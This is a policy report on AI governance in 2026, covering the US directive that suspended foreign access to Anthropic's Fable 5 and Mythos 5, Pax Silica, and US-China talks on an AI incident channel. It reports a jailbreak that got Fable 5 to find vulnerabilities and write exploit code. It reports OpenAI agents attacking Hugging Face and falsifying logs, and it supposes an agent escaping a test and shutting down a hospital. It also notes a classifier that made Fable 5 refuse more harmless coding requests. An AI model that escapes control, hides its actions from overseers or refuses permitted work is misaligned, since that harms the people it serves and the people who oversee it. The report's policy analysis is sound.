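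The support may still be sincere, since Chinese officials could want both global rules and an advantage from them, as American officials did in many arms control talks. But China's conduct is less consistent than its speeches. Three months after Xi spoke against an expansive idea of national security, his government proposed its own AI export controls. A better test would be whether China let foreign experts examine an unreleased model or accepted a rule that burdened its own companies. Neither WAICO nor the Dialogue has required China to do either.

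### What states without a frontier developer want

Most countries have no frontier model to protect and no prospect of building one soon, and they usually ask first for access. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). EJIL: Talk! identified universal access to AI and the ability to govern it as the one recurring theme that might lead to real commitments.

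Access includes the ability to judge whether a system is safe. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said in Geneva that countries in the global South lack the means to evaluate models, audit their security and help write standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, Xinhua). He added that China was helping to fill this gap, and his government presents WAICO in the same way.

More computing power alone wouldn't fill this gap. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that participants were highly independent in only two, where they controlled both the design and the resources. One of these, on South African languages, had no external funding and used a university's own hardware and cheap rented computing. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed.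 That study needed only one consumer graphics card, so the hospitals' limited role wasn't due to a lack of hardware.

Adan and colleagues recommend that joint tests give every participant direct access to the models, responsibility for at least one part of the work, and the right to publish. They also want long-term funding for permanent institutes, because credits and grants run out when a project ends. A proposed UN fund for AI could pay for some of this, but in July Baerbock said it was too early to discuss amounts, and the UN didn't expect to set it up before its new session began in September.

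Countries that want chips, models or training from the leading powers might accept inspections and safety rules in return, as in the proposal to sell the newest chips only to countries with approved regulation. They could instead take a competing offer with fewer conditions. If the United States and China compete for partners by asking for less, states with no frontier developer may get the technology without any common safety standard.

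## How American control of frontier models affected other governments in 2026

Most countries depend on American technology for at least part of their AI, so the US government can cut off their access. It did so in June 2026, when it barred every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, from two of Anthropic's most capable models. The 18-day ban followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon and began ten days after President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining new models.

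### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they disagreed on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk. It was the first American company to receive that label, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

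The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*) and permanently blocked it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

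The majority of the federal court in Washington found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

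The second designation therefore remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The ruling covers only American procurement, but its reasoning should interest any government that buys American AI. If a supplier's ability to restrict a model that a ministry depends on makes it a risk, so does its home government's power to order the restriction. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump told security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable or degrade the AI systems American personnel need for their missions. A week later his government made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way. Just Security's *The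 Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes the contradiction.

### Voluntary testing in May and June

Before the ban, the government examined frontier models with their developers' consent. On 5 May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. The companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are useful because safeguards can hide what a model can do. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and MeriTalk reported that the center had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

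Trump's executive order of 2 June added a more formal route for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Lobbying had reportedly cut the examination period from 90 days to 30. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out four steps:

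1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and a threshold for it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold.
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. Some accounts instead describe them as a wait before general release. The order doesn't mention allied governments, so it's unclear whether any of them could be a trusted partner.

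The order rejects mandatory licensing, but this limits only the powers that the order itself creates. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require licences for two models.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which it had already shared the original Mythos.

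Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter suspended access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreigners access without a licence, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Chatham House dates the shutdown to the next day, but Anthropic announced in its 12 June statement that it was already removing access.

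The letter cited two legal grounds but didn't describe the danger. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies them in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

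Anthropic understood that the government's concern was a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later explained that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited a vulnerability. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration said Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

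Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a broader reason in July. He said the directive rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. Kessler acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the directive and said the law didn't require them to.

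According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review doubts that letting a foreign national use Fable counts as "releasing" it under the regulations. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the government lifted it less than three weeks after issuing it, so a court may never rule on the question.

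The government eased the ban in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign employees. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he ended the licence requirement for both models. The letter left no export restriction on either model, although S&P Global calls the change a partial reversal.

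| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Users worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | Approved American organisations first, with wider access under discussion |

### What other governments lost and recovered

The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered access in early June, and the EU lost it days later because of the directive. Just Security reports that many close allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Their defenders lost access on a Friday evening. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, wrote that a nation which depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight".

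The G7 leaders met at Evian in France a few days later. Trump attended, as did Dario Amodei and other AI executives, but RUSI found that the meeting with European leaders didn't cover the directive and produced nothing conclusive. Participants discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. Chatham House warns that this would deepen fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with and without access.

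Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as Americans, but when Mythos 5 returned, the US government first approved only American organisations. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to the other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get its offer back. A foreign government might therefore need Washington's goodwill to use the more capable model, although export law no longer required a licence.

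The company also gave the US government several new commitments:

- early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- computing power for government testing and research.

It made no comparable promises to foreign governments in the same announcement, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. If the arrangement did become a template, other countries' own testers would need access too.

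OpenAI accepted similar treatment without receiving a directive. At the government's request, it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners and told officials who those partners were. This makes it harder to dismiss the June events as a quarrel with a single company. In the autumn, Britain also lost early access to new models because of a White House request, without a legal order.

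### What Washington offers its partners

Access through Project Glasswing is probably the most valuable offer, because partners can use a restricted model to repair their own systems. But the programme belongs to a company, so a partner's access depends on both that company and the US government.

The main government offer is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. The United States and five partners signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The State Department said the initiative would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has accused rivals of using dependency "as a leash". In the same remarks, published by the Hudson Institute, he said that American-led systems must become the global default, which would make many countries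 depend on the United States in much the same way.

On 25 June, while the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force, 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI at a Pax Silica summit. Helberg told them that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The EU had joined the initiative by then. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call Pax Silica unfocused and non-binding and note that it leaves out Canada.

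On 15 November, ten members signed the narrower San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No EU country signed. The signatories agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and said they would work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

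The declaration's preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but this wording doesn't guarantee anyone access to a particular model. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), also proposes five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience. That group would be a natural place for partners to ask for notice before the United States withdraws a model.

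China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The objection has some basis, since the signatories intend to share security arrangements that China cannot join. But Washington was preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing that same week, so a supply-chain coalition doesn't rule out talks with rivals.

Two days after the declaration, the leaders of the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) met in Manila and endorsed an AI Accelerator. It will coordinate and fund access to trusted AI, its deployment, and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific, according to ETV Bharat's *Quad Leaders Reaffirm Commitment To Free, Open Indo-Pacific* (2026). Trump also announced more than $85 million to expand trusted AI in the region, less than half the value of Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon. Mohan's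 *Quad leaders back $85 mn AI push* lists the $85 million separately from the accelerator, though some headlines treat it as the accelerator's budget.

Trump told the other Quad leaders that he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests", according to The Straits Times' *Trump makes AI push with Quad leaders as China rivalry grows*. The leaders also expressed grave concern about economic coercion through arbitrary export restrictions. They were evidently thinking of China, but the American directive in June had also restricted exports, and new American rules had just tightened South-east Asia's access to chips.

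The United States has also chosen voluntary promises at home, although domestic rules might have made access to American models more predictable for foreigners. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so neither the US government nor a foreign customer could use it to sue a company that dismissed its auditor or ignored the auditor's findings.

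These offers let Washington work with chosen partners while refusing global rules. Trump repeated that refusal at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Partners can gain money, technology and influence this way, but they have little to appeal to if Washington changes its mind, because their agreements rest on trust.

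### Whether the flaw justified the directive

The case for the directive starts with the underlying model's capabilities. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from those abilities, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Officials who heard that researchers had got past the safeguards couldn't know at once how serious the flaw was. Waiting might have let an attacker exploit it, while a short suspension would mainly cause inconvenience.

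The government also lacked a better legal tool. The new executive order gave it no power to recall a model, and Politico reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mayer Brown sees a factual basis for the risk that foreign military intelligence services would want these models. The outcome was arguably an improvement, too, because Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But Fable 5 also refused harmless coding requests more often.

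Anthropic's tests provide the main evidence against the directive. The company gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one piece of exploit code. These models included Kimi K2.7, which the directive could not affect because its developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese. If these results are right, attackers could get everything the ban denied them elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but another laboratory with the report could check it by repeating the tests.

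The government's evidence is harder to judge. Kessler told Congress that CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department that assesses such risks. Yet Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap and Kessler may have meant a wider assessment. Without CAISI's findings, an allied government can't tell whether officials acted on a serious danger or a minor one.

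The directive was also poorly matched to the supposed danger. It restricted people by nationality, although a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and it treated a British hospital's security team and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. It also covered Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to vetted defenders. A way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards was a weak reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", partly because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

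A suspension of a few days was therefore defensible given what officials might have known on 12 June. Cutting off allies for 18 days without publishing a reason is harder to defend. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on the market, could do what the report described. Government testers could probably have checked that claim within days.

A common measure of severity would make such disputes easier to settle. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are accurate. Because the companies writing the scale have their own models to protect, governments would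 need to check the scores themselves. AISI and similar institutes could do this if they had access to the models, but the June directive removed foreign access when those governments most needed an independent opinion.

### What allies could reasonably conclude

Allies could safely conclude that the US government can stop foreign access to a model within hours, and that an American developer will comply even if it disagrees. Anthropic publicly objected to the directive but obeyed it the same day. Microsoft, by contrast, has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. Going to court might help over months, but it would rarely restore a service on the day a government cut it off.

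They could also conclude that the power would outlast this directive. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary route. This threat makes companies much less free to refuse that route, and carrying it out would also harm foreign customers.

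It is less clear that allies changed their behaviour as a result. RUSI expected the directive to strengthen demand for national or European models and for open-weight ones, which Washington couldn't switch off. The directive probably didn't cause the technological sovereignty package that the European Commission had just announced, or the sovereign frontier model announced by a group of British companies, because projects of that size take months to prepare. Politicians' statements are weak evidence too, since Retailleau was campaigning for office and many Europeans had wanted less dependence on American technology long before June.

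However, governments joined an American declaration on AI during the ban, and nine of them signed another in November. This doesn't prove that they trusted American access, because signing had few drawbacks and refusing might have lost them future access. A country can dislike depending on a supplier and still have no equally good alternative. Public spending would be better evidence. If governments shifted contracts from American models to domestic or open-weight ones over the next few years, especially for critical systems, that would suggest they had taken the risk of dependence seriously.

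The episode also doesn't show how Washington would treat a different company or a more serious flaw. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so officials may have treated it more harshly than they would another company. The restrictions on OpenAI's release and on AISI's early access give more reason to worry that access could be revoked, but they were milder and involved requests instead of orders. Three cases in one year under one administration are still weak evidence of what the next administration would do.

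The June events also suggest that the US government could keep a promise to stop the release of dangerous models, since it can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening. However, the directive did not bar Anthropic from training a more capable successor.

Partners could ask for modest protection that lets the United States keep that power and still act at once in an emergency. The United States would promise to tell allied governments the reason in confidence, let their institutes test the alleged flaw, and review the restriction after a fixed number of days. Kessler's evidence to Congress suggests partners would have trouble getting even this. He expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

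## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States was negotiating with China on AI while deciding which allies could use American models. The two countries have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should meet to discuss AI's risks and benefits, and that the two governments should have a channel for AI incidents. None of these commitments limits what a developer may build, and neither government has agreed to let the other check its compliance.

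### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side explained its approach to AI risks, but they issued no joint statement. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. No second round took place before Biden left office.

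Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment is the clearest red line the two countries share, and it was easy to accept because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject its advice. The statement also relies on each country trusting the other to comply.

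### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

President Donald Trump and Xi held their first summit of 2026 in Beijing in May and agreed to create a Board of Trade to manage tariff cuts. Officials didn't begin the AI dialogue until September, at trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

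Security officials and diplomats led the Geneva talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the talks in September, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Both men were also responsible for the trade negotiations, so they had the authority to make a deal, but a trade dispute could easily interrupt their work on AI.

Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, Arab48 (2026) reported. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

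The White House published its account of the summit on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both:

| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
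| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | They agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept using "AI". The difference probably doesn't matter as long as both governments mean AI in general. It could matter later if an official took "super intelligence" literally and decided that an incident involving a less capable system didn't need reporting.

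The difference over the date is also small. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. According to United Daily News, the two sides agreed in September only that they would meet again in the fourth quarter, so officials could meet in December and still claim to have kept that looser promise.

The two texts describe the incident channel in nearly the same words. Both record an agreement to set up the channel, but neither records that it is open.

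The leaders interpreted the talks differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Stan reported that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

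### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

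China's official account of the meeting, published by Global Times (2026), was more modest. According to that account, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't state that Trump agreed to anything new.

Trump described a broader understanding. At a White House press conference the next day, he said that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, The Epoch Times), but he didn't explain what they were. He also said there that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

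These remarks are compatible if Trump wants the United States and China to set a few rules between themselves, without the UN. But he also told Fox News that he would reject any regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", which would probably rule out a limit on training frontier models.

Bessent made the most specific claim. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military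 AI* (2026).

Bessent's two sentences also describe different rules. If humans must take part in *any* military decision that uses AI, the rule would cover a defensive gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. If the rule covers only *major* operations, an army could let drones choose their own targets once a general had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also vague, because even an officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour counts as involved in each one.

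Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser reading. In September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He supports clear limits because commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice. But he said researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would have trouble choosing which decisions to reserve for humans.

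So far, the evidence for the agreement Bessent described is one American official's account of a private conversation. The agreement might still be real, since leaders sometimes reach an understanding in private before officials draft a text, and his account is consistent with Xi's public call for human control.

### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue and that officials had been working in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. No other report has confirmed the date, and there is no confirmed account of a meeting that day, so it is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November.

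By comparison, the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its farm group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. China's commerce ministry announced the farm talks the day after they ended, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The lack of a similar announcement about AI might mean that the AI meeting was delayed, or that the two governments preferred not to publicize a more sensitive subject.

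There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A private arrangement could exist, but it would be of little use if the companies and agencies that first notice an incident don't know whom to tell.

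### What an incident channel needs

A hypothetical case shows what the two governments would have to settle. An American company's AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts down its computers. The hospital knows that someone in the United States has attacked it, but not whether it was a company, a criminal or an intelligence agency.

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an AI "incident" includes a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, according to VOA's *US, China plan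 AI incident channel*. The hospital case would fit almost any definition. A model that copied itself to another computer inside its developer's network would be harder to classify, because it would have harmed nobody abroad but might be an early warning.

The governments also need a trigger, a threshold at which an incident requires a message. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would be fairly easy to recognise, but it could produce many minor alerts. A trigger based on damage would produce fewer, though the developer often can't see how much damage its agent has done. The governments could combine the two by requiring an alert for any intrusion into a hospital, power grid or military network, and for other intrusions only above an agreed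 level of harm.

A deadline for notice would leave less room for delay than a rule that asked only for promptness. A deadline that ran from the incident itself might be impossible to meet, so it would be more realistic to count from when the developer or its government first has good reason to suspect a connection. According to OpenAI's own technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company realised only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. VOA adds that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The first message could be short and provisional, with a fuller account a few days later.

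The channel needs named contacts on duty at both ends at all hours, with the authority to send a message before every department has approved it. Triolo thinks the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious candidate, although it couldn't speak for the armed forces. Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The channel therefore also needs a rule for passing messages up to them.

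The Chinese hospital would want to know how the agent got in so that it could close the gap. But the answer might reveal an unknown software flaw that American intelligence also uses, or show how capable the company's unreleased model is. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender could start with facts that help the victim without describing the model, such as the network addresses the agent used, the accounts it created and when the company switched it off. The governments would also have to agree not to publish each other's messages or use them to justify sanctions.

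*A rule for incidents caused by companies.* The US government can't warn China about an escaped agent if the developer hasn't reported it. Triolo said that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The new US AI task force is a step in this direction, while China's filing rules for public AI services don't cover models that companies use only internally. The two governments would also have to decide how to treat reports. A company will hesitate to report an accident if its own government may punish it for doing so, and a government will hesitate to pass on the report if the other side treats it as an admission of responsibility.

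Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed a similar agenda for November in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. It suggested that the two countries first agree on how to classify risks, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. The last item goes further than anything in the September texts. The account also called for a fuller role for China and other countries in discussions of AI, which Washington is less likely to welcome.

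### Why a message might not be believed

Governments could lie even through a well-designed channel. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way. An intelligence agency caught inside a foreign network could claim that an AI agent had escaped, and a channel for accidents might make that excuse more plausible.

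An example with invented numbers shows when a warning would help. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the attack on the hospital was deliberate. Suppose also that an innocent American government would send a prompt and detailed warning 80% of the time, but a guilty one would send it only 20% of the time, because the details would expose its operation. After a warning, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 10%. Without a warning, it rises to about 63%.

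If a guilty government is as likely as an innocent one to send a message, the chance stays at 30% after the message arrives. The channel is therefore most useful for messages that a guilty government would be reluctant to send, such as a warning that arrives before the victim has noticed the attack and contains enough information to stop it. A general assurance sent days later would be weak evidence of innocence.

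The same calculation shows that having the channel carries a risk. Once officials expect a warning, silence looks suspicious, so an American company that hadn't noticed its agent's escape could make its government look guilty. This is another reason to agree on reporting duties for companies before relying on the channel.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule limiting China's access to computing power. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from avoiding chip controls by renting the chips in other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

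A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. These countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's maximum speed by the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, they would take more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that several governments use to identify a frontier model. The rule therefore allows modest commercial use without a licence, but not renting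 enough capacity abroad to train a frontier model. Data centres that share work count together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one training run between connected sites.

The rule has several other provisions:

- Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will divert them.
- Recipients in those five countries are exempt if they belong to a company with headquarters in the United States, but the exemption comes with monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
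- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt from the limit on rented computing power.
- Data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- The rule formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced.

It also applies to chips already installed. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs American permission if it later starts renting enough of its capacity to a Chinese company. Suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers, and if the centre won't provide that information, BIS presumes that the suppliers know of a prohibited use.

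As with the June directive, the rule's legal basis is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to its export regulations, and that it had supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A court might decide that BIS still needs a new law.

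BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (BIS (2026)). Bessent's department therefore helped write a restriction on Chinese AI companies while he led the talks on reducing AI risks. He told CNBC that the race and the agreement on military AI were "two very different" matters, and that the United States had to stay ahead in the race.

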